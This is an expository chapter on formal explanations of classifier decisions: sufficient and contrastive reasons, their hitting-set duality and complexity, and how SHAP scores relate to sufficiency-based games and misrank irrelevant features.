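Each of A's sufficient reasons, {1,2} and {2,3}, shares at least one feature with each of A's contrastive explanations, {2} and {1,3}. A set that shares a feature with every set in a collection is a hitting set of that collection, and it is minimal if removing any feature would stop it from being one. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proved that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The result builds on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

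A set S of features is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. If S misses some contrastive explanation Y, then changing only features in Y can alter the class while everything in S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some input agrees with the instance on S but has another class. The features in which that input differs from the instance contain a contrastive explanation, which S misses. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. By the same argument, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets.

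For decision trees, this leads to a fast method. For each path to a leaf with a different class, the method lists the features whose values in the instance conflict with that path. It then removes any list that contains another, and the remaining lists are the contrastive explanations. The running example can be written as a tree that tests x₁ and then either x₂ or x₃, with two paths to class 0. One requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and conflicts with A only on feature 2. The other requires x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0, and conflicts with A on features 1 and 3. A's two contrastive explanations are therefore {2} and {1, 3}, and any minimal hitting set of them is a sufficient reason.

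The path an instance takes through a decision tree is often a poor explanation compared with a sufficient reason. In an example from Marques-Silva, the path tests all five features, but two of them are enough to guarantee the class.

Hitting sets also help find a smallest sufficient reason when the contrastive explanations are not known in advance. The algorithm proposes a smallest set that hits every set collected so far, and a solver looks for a counterexample. If the solver finds one, the features in which the counterexample differs from the instance become another set to hit. For A, a run could go as follows.

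| Sets to hit | Proposal | Counterexample | New set to hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ∅ | (0,0,0) | {1,2,3} |
| {1,2,3} | {1} | (1,0,1) | {2} |
| {1,2,3}, {2} | {2} | (0,1,0) | {1,3} |
| {1,2,3}, {2}, {1,3} | {1,2} | none | |

Every sufficient set must hit all the collected sets, so none can be smaller than the last proposal. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice, and that this approach is often faster than searching for a smallest reason directly.

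### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason for the instance, and necessary if it occurs in all of them. In A, all three features are relevant, but only feature 2 is necessary. In B, features 1 and 2 are both necessary, and feature 3 is irrelevant. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) uses the word "facets" for items that are relevant but not necessary, like features 1 and 3 in A.

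Contrastive explanations give the same relevant features as sufficient reasons. If a feature belongs to a sufficient reason, removing it from that reason leaves a set that shares no feature with some contrastive explanation, so that explanation must contain the removed feature. The same argument works in the other direction.

A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can alter the class, which makes it a contrastive explanation by itself. This is easy to test for any classifier whose features have few possible values. Changing two necessary features at once may leave the class unchanged. Darwiche and Hirth give the classifier (X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z). If X, Y and Z are all true, changing any one of them alters the class, but changing both X and Y does not. The class then has a different sufficient reason, ¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z.

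"Irrelevant" has a strong technical meaning. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, point out that if a sufficient set contains an irrelevant feature, some smaller set without that feature is also sufficient, so one never needs to mention the feature to guarantee the class. But the classifier may still use a feature that is irrelevant for one instance. If x₁ changed to 0 in B, the class would depend entirely on x₃.

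The difference between relevant and necessary features matters when a feature is legally protected, such as a person's sex. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) defines a decision as biased if changing only protected features could alter it. If some but not all of the sufficient reasons for a decision contain protected features, that decision is unbiased, but the classifier is certain to make a biased decision about somebody else. Suppose x₁ is protected in the running example. A keeps its class when x₁ changes, so the decision on A is unbiased. But one of A's two reasons contains x₁, and the decision on B is biased because B changes class when x₁ changes.

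### How hard are these questions?

The hardest step in the deletion algorithm is checking whether a set is sufficient. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) restates the known result that this problem is coNP-complete if the classifier is an arbitrary formula. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves similar hardness results for image classifiers and uses approximate explanations instead.

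Deciding whether a feature is relevant is even harder in general. The problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, but checking the proof may require solving a coNP problem. To prove that feature i is relevant, one can give a sufficient set containing i and a counterexample showing that the set is not sufficient without i. The counterexample is quick to check, but checking that the original set is sufficient may be slow.

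| Classifier | Check sufficiency | Find one reason | Find a smallest reason | Decide relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth table | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuit | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-complete |
| Arbitrary formula or neural network | coNP-complete | one solver call per feature | Σ₂ᴾ-hard | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

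The running times for truth tables are less useful than they look, because the table itself has 2ⁿ rows. For decision trees, a program can easily decide relevance by listing all the contrastive explanations and checking which features occur in them. A smallest contrastive explanation is also easy to find, but finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard. For circuits, a program can easily check whether a set of features is sufficient by counting the inputs that match the instance on those features and have its class. Huang and Marques-Silva argue from the circuit result that, unless P = NP, any score that is 0 exactly for irrelevant features must be hard to compute on these circuits, because one could decide relevance by checking which scores are 0.

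The order of difficulty in these results differs from the one for SHAP scores. For example, a single sufficient reason is easy to find for naive Bayes classifiers and for every monotonic classifier that runs in polynomial time. A classifier is monotonic if raising a feature never lowers the class. Two runs of a monotonic classifier are enough to check sufficiency, one with all the free features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. If both runs give the same class, so does every setting of the free features in between.

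Marques-Silva illustrates this with a student's grade. The final score is the higher of the project mark and a weighted sum of the other marks (0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework), and a score of at least 9 earns an A. A student has 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and 0 for the project. If the quiz mark could vary, the score could fall to 6.5, and if the exam mark could vary, it could fall to 3.5, so both must be fixed to guarantee an A. If only the homework and project marks vary, the score is still at least 9. The quiz and exam marks are therefore a sufficient reason for the A.

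Solvers can be fast in practice even when a problem is hard in theory. Marques-Silva reports that they find reasons for random forests with thousands of nodes, about the size that people commonly use. But in 2022 these methods could only handle neural networks with a few tens of neurons.

### Too many reasons, and reasons that are too long

Critics object that a decision can have a huge number of sufficient reasons. For example, if a classifier outputs the majority value of 21 binary features and all of them are 1, any 11 features form a sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 in total. That is too many to read, and showing one at random may be misleading.

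The complete reason is often a much more compact summary. For this classifier, it is the condition that at least 11 of the features are 1. Another option is to count how often each feature occurs in the reasons and turn the counts into scores. For decision trees, there are never more contrastive explanations than leaves, and *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) uses this to compute all of them in polynomial time.

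A single reason can also be too long to be useful. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, mention the concern that people may not be able to understand reasons with many features. Bassan and colleagues trace the length to the strictness of the definition, since one exceptional input can force another feature into a reason. The usual remedy is to require only that the class stays the same with probability at least δ:

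Pr(f(z) = c | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ.

If all eight inputs of the running example are equally likely and δ is 0.75, feature 2 alone is enough for B, because three of the four inputs with x₂ = 0 have class 0. This explanation is half as long as the sufficient reason {1,2}, but it is wrong for a quarter of the inputs it covers. It also depends on the population, unlike an explanation under the strict definition.

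Under the relaxed definition, a larger set can be worse than a smaller one. For example, fixing x₃ = 1 as well as x₂ = 0 lowers the probability of class 0 from 3/4 to 1/2. The deletion algorithm can therefore return a set that is not minimal. If it starts with all of B's features and tries removing them in the order 1, 2, 3, it returns {1,2}, although {2} is enough. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding a minimal set under this definition is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which the strict version is easy.

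They also show that the difficulty does not arise when explaining a whole model. If one averages the probability over all instances, adding features can never lower it, and a minimal set can be found in polynomial time for decision trees. The same holds for any model, including neural networks, if a fixed dataset serves as the population. But such a set shows which features determine the model's output on average, which may not be much help to someone who wants to know why a bank refused their loan.

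### Inputs that cannot occur

The definition of a sufficient set covers every combination of values, including impossible ones. The interventional game has the same problem. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a man, the only sufficient reason for class 0 is that he is male and not pregnant. "Not pregnant" is needed only to rule out pregnant men.

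The obvious solution is to consider only inputs that satisfy known constraints, such as "men are not pregnant". Being male is then sufficient by itself. Every ordinary sufficient reason contains one that is sufficient under the constraints, so explanations can become shorter.

However, constraints can also create new reasons. Suppose a classifier uses only sex and outputs 1 for women. For a pregnant woman, being pregnant is then a sufficient reason for class 1 because it implies being a woman, although the classifier does not use pregnancy. The conditional game can similarly give credit to unused features. There can be many such reasons. Suppose a classifier outputs the value of one feature, which is 1 exactly when at least 10 of 20 other features are 1. An instance whose features are all 1 then has 184,756 superfluous reasons, each consisting of 10 of those 20 features.

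Cooper and Amgoud therefore prefer reasons with greater coverage, which apply to more of the possible inputs. Being a woman covers everyone who is pregnant and many others, so it replaces being pregnant as the explanation. In the example with 20 other features, only the copied feature remains. But coverage cannot distinguish between two features that always have the same value, since they cover the same inputs. Cooper and Amgoud suggest keeping only one of these equivalent explanations, but the method doesn't ensure that it contains the feature the classifier uses.

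Coverage also makes the computation harder. Checking whether a sufficient set has the best possible coverage is complete for Π₂ᴾ, which is to Σ₂ᴾ as coNP is to NP. Checking only the inputs in a dataset takes much less computation. With m rows and n features, testing a set takes about mn steps and finding a minimal one about mn², and neither requires knowing how the classifier works inside. Létoffé and colleagues recommend this approach for complex models.

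However, the guarantee covers only the rows in the dataset. When sufficient reasons cover all possible inputs, no input can satisfy reasons for two different classes, since it would then have to belong to both. Reasons from a dataset can lack this property. Cooper and Amgoud imagine an explainer that classifies a mouse as a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so it satisfies reasons for two different classes.

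## How average-based scores and sufficient reasons are connected

SHAP scores and sufficient reasons both depend on what a classifier does when some features keep the instance's values and the others vary. A SHAP score uses the average output over all such inputs, while a set of features is sufficient if all such inputs have the same class. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) connects these ideas by defining two games that keep Shapley's formula and change only the value assigned to each set of features.

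### Three games on the same features

Let x be the instance, c its predicted class and z a random input. The worth of a feature set S depends on the game.

- In the average game, it is the expected output when the features in S are known: E[f(z) | z_S = x_S].
- In the same-class game, it is the probability that the class stays the same: Pr(f(z) = c | z_S = x_S).
- In the sufficiency game, it is 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise.

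The table gives these numbers for the running example, with all eight inputs equally likely.

| Known features | A: average and same-class | A: sufficiency | B: average | B: same-class | B: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
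| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the classes are 0 and 1, the average output is the probability of class 1, so the average game and the same-class game are identical for an instance of class 1, such as A. For an instance of class 0, such as B, each coalition's worth in one game is 1 minus its worth in the other, so the scores differ only in sign. B's Shapley values are (−1/4, −3/8, 1/8) in the average game and (1/4, 3/8, −1/8) in the same-class game. In the same-class game, a positive score means the feature favours the predicted class.

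With three or more classes, the two games can differ a lot. Létoffé and colleagues use a classifier with two binary features that outputs class 1 if x₁ = 1 and class 2x₂ otherwise. For the instance (1,1), the only sufficient reason is {1}. The average class over all four inputs is (0 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1, which equals the predicted class even though fixing no features does not guarantee that class. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are −1/4 and 1/4 in the average game, but 1/2 and 0 in the same-class game.

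The average game also depends on the numbers assigned to the classes. If class 2 were renumbered as class 5, feature 1's score in the average game would change from −1/4 to −11/8, even though the classifier would still separate the inputs in the same way. The same-class scores would not change.

Using the same-class game in practice only requires running the SHAP tool on a function that outputs 1 if an input has the instance's class and 0 otherwise, instead of on the classifier itself. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees with more than two classes, which earlier work had used to show problems with SHAP scores. The ordinary SHAP tool gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one in 43 of 112 instances, and the modified version did so in none. This is encouraging, but six hand-picked trees are a small test. For a two-class model, the change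 can at most reverse the signs of the exact scores, so it cannot change which features have the largest absolute scores.

### From probabilities to guarantees

If every input has a positive probability, a set of features is sufficient exactly when its worth in the same-class game is 1. When S is sufficient, every input that agrees with x on S has class c, so the probability of c is 1. Otherwise, at least one of these inputs has another class, and the worth is below 1 because that input has a positive probability.

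A set of features is sufficient for the class only if its worth is exactly 1. If 20 binary features are unknown and only one of the 2²⁰ ways to fill them in changes the class, the worth is about 0.999999, and random sampling would probably miss the exception.

Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so its worth in the same-class game stays at 1 and every further marginal contribution is 0. Huang and Marques-Silva state the corresponding result for the average game. If S is sufficient, all inputs that agree with x on S have the same output, so their average is that output, and adding a feature to S doesn't change it.

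Every nonzero contribution therefore comes from a feature joining an insufficient set. The table shows where the same-class score of feature 3 in B comes from.

| Feature 3 joins | Worth before | Worth after | Contribution | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted contributions add up to −1/8. Both nonzero contributions come from sets that are insufficient with or without feature 3, so feature 3 changes the probability of class 0 but never helps to guarantee it.

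Feature 2 in A, by contrast, makes three of the four sets it can join sufficient. In the sufficiency game, each of these three contributions counts as 1, and the contribution to the empty set, which remains insufficient, counts as 0.

The result for the average game requires the output to stay the same, not just the class. Many people use SHAP to explain a predicted probability. In the earlier admissions example, work experience and good enough grades guarantee admission, but the other two features can still change the probability, so adding them to a sufficient set can also contribute to their scores.

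### Guarantees with exceptions

A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to preserve the class with probability at least δ, so the sets that qualify are those with a worth of at least δ in the same-class game. Giving these sets a worth of 1 and all others 0 defines another game, which is the sufficiency game when δ = 1.

At lower thresholds, the game can lose the properties that make the sufficiency game useful. For B and δ = 3/4, the sets {2}, {1,2} and {1,2,3} are worth 1, but {2,3} is worth 0 because its worth in the same-class game is 1/2, which is below δ. Feature 3 therefore contributes −1 when it joins feature 2. The Shapley values are (1/3, 5/6, −1/6), so the irrelevant feature 3 has a nonzero score again.

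This cannot happen if δ is close enough to 1. With n equally likely binary features, an insufficient set has at least one exception among at most 2ⁿ inputs, so its worth is at most 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Any threshold above that gives the sufficiency game. But for 20 features the threshold must exceed 0.999999, which hardly relaxes the definition.

### Features as voters

The sufficiency game is a simple game, like the voting games discussed earlier. Every set of features has value 0 or 1, and adding features never turns a winning set into a losing one. The full set wins because it fixes the whole input, and the empty set loses because the classifier is not constant. The minimal winning coalitions are by definition the sufficient reasons, and a necessary feature corresponds to a voter with a veto.

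The null players are exactly the irrelevant features. If feature i belongs to a sufficient reason R, then R without i is insufficient, so i is not a null player. Conversely, suppose S is insufficient but S ∪ {i} is sufficient. Then S ∪ {i} contains a sufficient reason, which must include i, because otherwise S would contain it and be sufficient.

In this game, though not in every game, a Shapley or Banzhaf value of 0 also proves that a feature is irrelevant. No contribution is negative, and both formulas give every contribution a positive weight, so a feature scores 0 only if all its contributions are 0. Feature 3 in B is evidence for the other class, but it gets the same score of 0 as a feature that the classifier never uses.

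*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) emphasises the connection with voting. Unlike the average game, this kind of characteristic function has a history in the study of voting power. Shapley and Shubik used one in 1954, and so did most later measures, including Banzhaf's.

Huang and Marques-Silva describe the same game as a Boolean function, with a variable sᵢ that is 1 if feature i is known. For A, the function is (s₁ ∧ s₂) ∨ (s₂ ∧ s₃). Its prime implicants are the sufficient reasons. None of them is redundant, whereas the classifier itself has a redundant prime implicant, x₂ ∧ x₃.

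The Shapley value of the sufficiency game is a function of the list of sufficient reasons, because the list contains the minimal winning sets and these determine all the other winning sets, as in any voting game. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) nevertheless rules out the Shapley value as a way to combine sufficient reasons into scores, on the grounds that marginal contributions involve arbitrary sets of features, while the list contains only the minimal winning ones. The formula does refer to other sets, but the list determines which of them win.

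For A, one can calculate the scores directly from the list. Every set that contains {1,2} gets a worth of 1, and every set that contains {2,3} gets another 1. The full set contains both reasons, so it gets 2, and 1 must be subtracted. The game is thus a sum of three joint effects, of {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}, with weights 1, 1 and −1. The Shapley value divides each effect equally among the features in its set, so feature 2 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and features 1 and 3 each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The Banzhaf values are 3/4 for feature 2 and 1/4 for each of the others.

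### The same scores from "why" and "why not"

Another option is the contrastive game, in which a set S of features is worth 1 if changing only features in S can change the class, and 0 otherwise. Its minimal winning coalitions are the contrastive explanations.

Changing features in S can alter the class exactly when the features outside S do not guarantee it. If v is the sufficiency game and N the set of all features, the worth of S in the contrastive game is therefore

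1 − v(N∖S) = v(N) − v(N∖S),

which is the definition of the dual of v. As shown earlier, a game and its dual have the same Shapley values and the same Banzhaf values. Nobody has to decide whether importance should come from sufficient reasons or from contrastive explanations, at least when using one of these two formulas.

The table shows the sets for which each feature of A is a swing player.

| Feature | Sets in the sufficiency game | Sets in the contrastive game | Shapley | Banzhaf |
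|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2} | {3} | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2 | {1}, {3}, {1,3} | {1}, {3}, ∅ | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | {2} | {1} | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The sets in the two games can be paired as in the earlier proof. Létoffé and colleagues prove the equality for Shapley values and note that their theorem also applies outside machine learning, to any two families of sets with the same hitting-set relationship as sufficient and contrastive sets.

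### AND and OR

The classifiers x₁ ∧ x₂ and x₁ ∨ x₂, each with two binary features, both assign class 1 to the instance (1,1). Both feature values are needed to guarantee that class for x₁ ∧ x₂, while either one is enough for x₁ ∨ x₂.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | {1,2} | {1} and {2} |
| Contrastive explanations | {1} and {2} | {1,2} |
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
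| Shapley values, sufficiency game | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley values, average game | 3/8 and 3/8 | 1/8 and 1/8 |

Labreuche (2022), in *Explanation of Pseudo-Boolean Functions using Cooperative Game Theory and Prime Implicants*, uses this example to argue that feature attribution cannot represent sufficiency. His baseline game sets unknown features to 0, and he assumes that raising a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the output.

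For a two-class model, his game is the same as the sufficiency game for the instance whose features are all 1. Setting the features in S to 1 and the rest to 0 makes the rest as unfavourable to class 1 as possible. If the model still predicts class 1, it does so whatever values the remaining features take, so S is sufficient. The objection therefore also applies to the sufficiency game, and replacing the average game with it does not help.

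If all inputs are equally likely, the average game gives different Shapley scores for AND and OR, so it is too strong to claim that Shapley scores in general cannot distinguish them. The scores are lower for OR, even though each feature is sufficient alone, because OR outputs 1 for three quarters of all inputs, which leaves little to explain, whereas AND does so for only a quarter. Each feature scores 1/8 under OR, and that score doesn't show that the feature guarantees the class.

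With two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds alone and what the full set loses without it. In the sufficiency game, these two numbers are 0 and 1 for AND, and 1 and 0 for OR. Both pairs average to 1/2, but reporting the two numbers separately would distinguish the classifiers. Watson and Gultchin (2021) similarly argue that explanations should be built on sufficiency and necessity, and connect several explanation methods to probabilities of causation.

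The same two numbers can describe a whole set of features. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats a set as one player and all the remaining features as the other. It proves that searching for a small set that does well on a combined measure of sufficiency and necessity amounts to maximising a lower bound on that set's Shapley value. Shapley values therefore have a role in choosing a set, but the scores of individual features still do not show which sets are sufficient.

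Information is lost when a game is turned into scores or when the sufficiency game replaces the same-class game. With equally likely binary features and two classes, the same-class game for a single instance determines the class of every input. For B, the set {2,3} has a worth of 1/2, so only one of the two inputs that agree with B on these features has class 0. That input is B itself, so the other, (0,0,1), must have class 1. Going from larger to smaller sets, each set adds one new input, which differs from B in every feature outside the set. The eight worths therefore determine all eight classes, which the three scores cannot do.

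### Rewarding small reasons

Labreuche proposes a score that does distinguish AND from OR. A feature's score is 1/|S|, where S is the smallest sufficient reason (in his terms, minimal winning coalition) that contains it. If no sufficient reason contains the feature, its score is 0. Here are the scores for three classifiers when all three features equal 1.

| Classifier | Sufficient reasons | Shapley value of each feature | Banzhaf value of each feature | Labreuche's score of each feature |
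|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | {1,2,3} | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Majority | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| OR | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |

The Shapley values of the sufficiency game are the same for AND, OR and majority. The Banzhaf values distinguish majority from the other two, but they must be the same for AND and OR because these are duals. Labreuche's score distinguishes all three, and its reciprocal is easy to interpret as the size of the smallest sufficient reason containing the feature.

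He requires four things of a score that represents sufficiency:

- An irrelevant feature scores 0.
- A feature that is sufficient alone scores 1.
- No feature scores higher than a necessary one.
- If every sufficient reason containing i is at least as large as some sufficient reason containing j, then i scores no higher than j.

Labreuche's score satisfies all four conditions, but the last one prevents it from distinguishing some necessary features from replaceable ones. His example is the function x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), with a fourth feature that the function ignores. For the instance with all features equal to 1, the sufficient reasons are {1,2} and {1,3}, and the scores are (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0). Feature 1 is necessary, while features 2 and 3 can replace each other, yet all three score the same. Any score that meets the last condition must produce this tie, because the smallest sufficient reason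 containing each of these features has size two. The Shapley values are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0), which rank feature 1 first.

Labreuche also extends the idea to functions whose outputs are numbers rather than just win or lose. He divides the worth of each set among its members by some standard rule, and feature i's score is the largest share it gets in any set containing it. In his example, feature 1 is worth 3 alone, and features 2 and 3 are worth 1 each. The pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 4, 3 and 4, and all three features together are worth 5. Dividing each set's worth in proportion to what its members are worth alone gives features 2 and 3 a share of 1 each in the full set, but 2 each in the pair {2,3}. The final scores are (3, 2, 2).

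These scores add up to 7, although the full set is worth only 5. Labreuche proves that if the division rule is efficient, the scores always add up to at least the worth of the full set, so they cannot show how much of a prediction came from each feature. He also proves that irrelevant features still score 0 and interchangeable features still score the same, if the division rule has these properties.

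For games with worths of 0 and 1, Labreuche states that proportional division reproduces his original score. But the formula as written divides by zero for AND, because neither feature has any worth alone. Dividing the worth equally in such cases would give the ignored feature in his four-feature example a share of 1/3 in the set {1,2,4}. The statement holds if only features that can make a difference within the set receive a share.

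With the Shapley value as the division rule, the scores in the four-feature example are (2/3, 1/2, 1/2, 0). This version ranks the necessary feature first and still distinguishes AND from OR, but it violates Labreuche's last condition. It may be better for someone who cares more about necessity than about the size of the smallest reason. Labreuche's proposal covers only binary features and a baseline of 0, and he lists other features and baselines as possible extensions.

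### Building the game from explanations

The Shapley formula in principle requires a model retrained for every subset of features, and existing methods avoid this by estimating average outputs from samples. *Building a Bridge Between the Shapley Value, Prime Implicants and Counterfactual Explanations* (Willot, 2026) investigates whether, and under what conditions, prime implicants and counterfactual explanations could provide a textbook cooperative game instead. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the instance that has a different class. The paper follows an algorithm that lists the explanations one at a time, and examines how many remain to be found and what upper and lower bounds on the Shapley values are available at each step.

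Mishra, Dervovic and Magazzeni (2023) had already connected counterfactual explanations with game-theoretic scores, including SHAP. They modified both kinds of explanation and proved that the two are equivalent under certain conditions.

Definitions of a textbook game vary, and some require superadditivity. Harvard's course notes *Feature Attribution* (2026) define this as v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all disjoint sets S and T. In the notes' taxi example, two of three students save $6 by riding together, but all three save nothing because of the detour, so the game is not superadditive.

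The sufficiency game is superadditive exactly when every two sufficient reasons share a feature. If two reasons share no feature, each is worth 1, but together they are also worth only 1. If every two reasons overlap, two disjoint sets of features cannot both be worth 1, so the game is superadditive. The sufficiency game is superadditive for AND but not for OR. For A, it is superadditive because both reasons contain feature 2. The contrastive game for A is not, because {2} and {1,3} do not overlap. Both games still have the same Shapley values. Létoffé and colleagues note that Shapley's original formulation required superadditivity and that later work dropped the requirement.

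The sufficiency game for A shows how a partial list of explanations can bound Shapley values. Every set that contains a known sufficient reason wins, and every set that is disjoint from at least one known contrastive explanation loses. The other sets are undecided, except the full set, which always wins. The bounds below are the lowest and highest Shapley values across all simple games consistent with what is known so far.

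| Explanation found | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: {2} | 0 to 1/2 | 1/3 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Sufficient: {1,2} | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | 0 to 1/6 |
| Sufficient: {2,3} | 0 to 1/6 | 2/3 to 1 | 0 to 1/6 |
| Contrastive: {1,3} | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

After three explanations, feature 2 is certain to have the highest score, although the exact scores require a fourth. Stopping early like this could save a lot of work for classifiers with many reasons. The earlier majority classifier with 21 features also has many reasons, but all its features have the same score, so bounds could never separate them.

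## Do Shapley scores mislead about which features matter?

In the sufficiency game, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the average game, which the SHAP tool uses, irrelevant features often have nonzero scores and relevant ones sometimes score 0. Huang and Marques-Silva consider this reason enough to reject SHAP scores as explanations. Their argument has two premises:

1. A feature's importance for a decision should be 0 if the feature is irrelevant, and different from 0 if it is relevant.
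2. SHAP scores violate this rule in both directions.

Some researchers conclude that SHAP scores can mislead people about which features matter. Their argument concerns exact scores, so it would apply even if the SHAP tool made no estimation errors.

The running example proves the second premise. In B, feature 3 occurs in no sufficient reason, but its SHAP score is 1/8. In A, feature 1 belongs to the sufficient reason {1,2}, but its score is 0. It is less clear whether the first premise is true, and whether the fault lies in Shapley's formula, the averages that go into it, or the way people read the scores.

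### How often the scores break the rule

A nonzero score for an irrelevant feature would do little harm if it were always the smallest score. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore distinguish four issues, I1 to I4, and later papers by the same group add I5 and I6.

| Issue | What happens |
|---|---|
| I1 | An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score. |
| I2 | An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one. |
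| I3 | A relevant feature has a score of 0. |
| I4 | I1 and I3 occur in the same instance. |
| I5 | An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all. |
| I6 | An irrelevant feature and a relevant one have scores with the same sign. |

B is an example of I1, and A is an example of I3. To find out how common the first four issues are, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features, with all inputs equally likely. One can check the 256 functions of three features by hand, because renaming the features, swapping 0 and 1 in a feature, or swapping the two classes does not affect whether an issue occurs, which leaves only 14 types.

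| Issue | Functions of three features | Functions of four features |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | 232 (90.6%) | 65,320 (99.67%) |
| I2 | 0 | 40,448 (61.72%) |
| I3 | 32 (12.5%) | 7,800 (11.90%) |
| I4 | 0 | 2,592 (3.96%) |

The percentages overstate how often a single applicant or patient would be affected, because a function counts as soon as one of its instances has the issue. Functions of four features have 1,048,576 instances in total, with 105,184 cases of I2, where an irrelevant feature is ranked above a relevant one. I2 therefore affects at most about one decision in ten. For I4, the figure is about one in 200.

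With three features, the SHAP ranking never puts an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, but with four it can. Huang and Marques-Silva give a classifier that outputs 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. The instance (1,1,1,1) has class 0 because all three of those features are 1. Their values guarantee class 0 whatever x₄ is, so {1,2,3} is the only sufficient reason and feature 4 is irrelevant. But the SHAP scores are −23/192 (about −0.12) for each of features 1, 2 and 3, and 11/64 (about 0.17) for feature 4. Across all classifiers with four features, every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one in more than 1,500 instances.

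In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) checked whether such cases also occur in realistic models by computing exact scores for two published decision trees and for decision diagrams they built from five public datasets. The table also includes the six small trees on which they had earlier tested the SHAP tool.

| Model | Instances checked | Instances with I2 |
|---|---|---|
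| Trees for six benchmark datasets | 64 to 1,024 each | 3.1% to 59.4% |
| Tree for diagnosing meningitis | 768 | 19.7% |
| Tree for judging whether watermelons are ripe | 486 | 16.9% |
| Decision diagrams for five datasets | 66 to 200 each | 11.5% to 33.3% |

Relevant features with a score of exactly 0 were much rarer. The six benchmark trees had none, and the researchers report two instances in the meningitis tree.

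I would not read too much into the exact percentages. The six benchmarks are artificial datasets based on logical rules such as parity, and all the scores are calculated as if every combination of feature values were equally likely, which is not true of patients or watermelons. The figures also measure how often two definitions disagree, not how often a person draws a wrong conclusion. Still, they show that the disagreement is not limited to a few tiny functions.

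### Counterexamples of any size

Checking every function is infeasible with more than a few features, so Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that the issues occur in functions with arbitrarily many features. Their simple constructions help explain where the disagreement comes from.

For I1, suppose a bank applies a lenient rule to applicants with a guarantor and a strict rule to everyone else. The lenient rule accepts everybody the strict rule accepts and some others too. One applicant has a guarantor but fails the lenient rule. If having a guarantor and some other facts together ensure the refusal, those other facts ensure it alone, because anybody who fails the lenient rule also fails the strict one. The guarantor is therefore irrelevant. But learning that an applicant has a guarantor never lowers the average chance of approval, and raises it if one knows nothing else, so the guarantor's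 SHAP score is positive.

To produce I3, a classifier can apply one rule to either of two separate blocks of features, with another feature as a switch that selects the block. The instance must be one that the classifier accepts and in which both blocks have the same values. Swapping the blocks in any set of known features gives a set of the same size, and hence the same Shapley weight. Adding the switch changes the values of these two sets by opposite amounts, so the switch scores 0, although it is relevant. In the running example, which is the smallest case, x₁ is the switch, x₂ and x₃ are blocks of one feature each, and both blocks are 1 in A.

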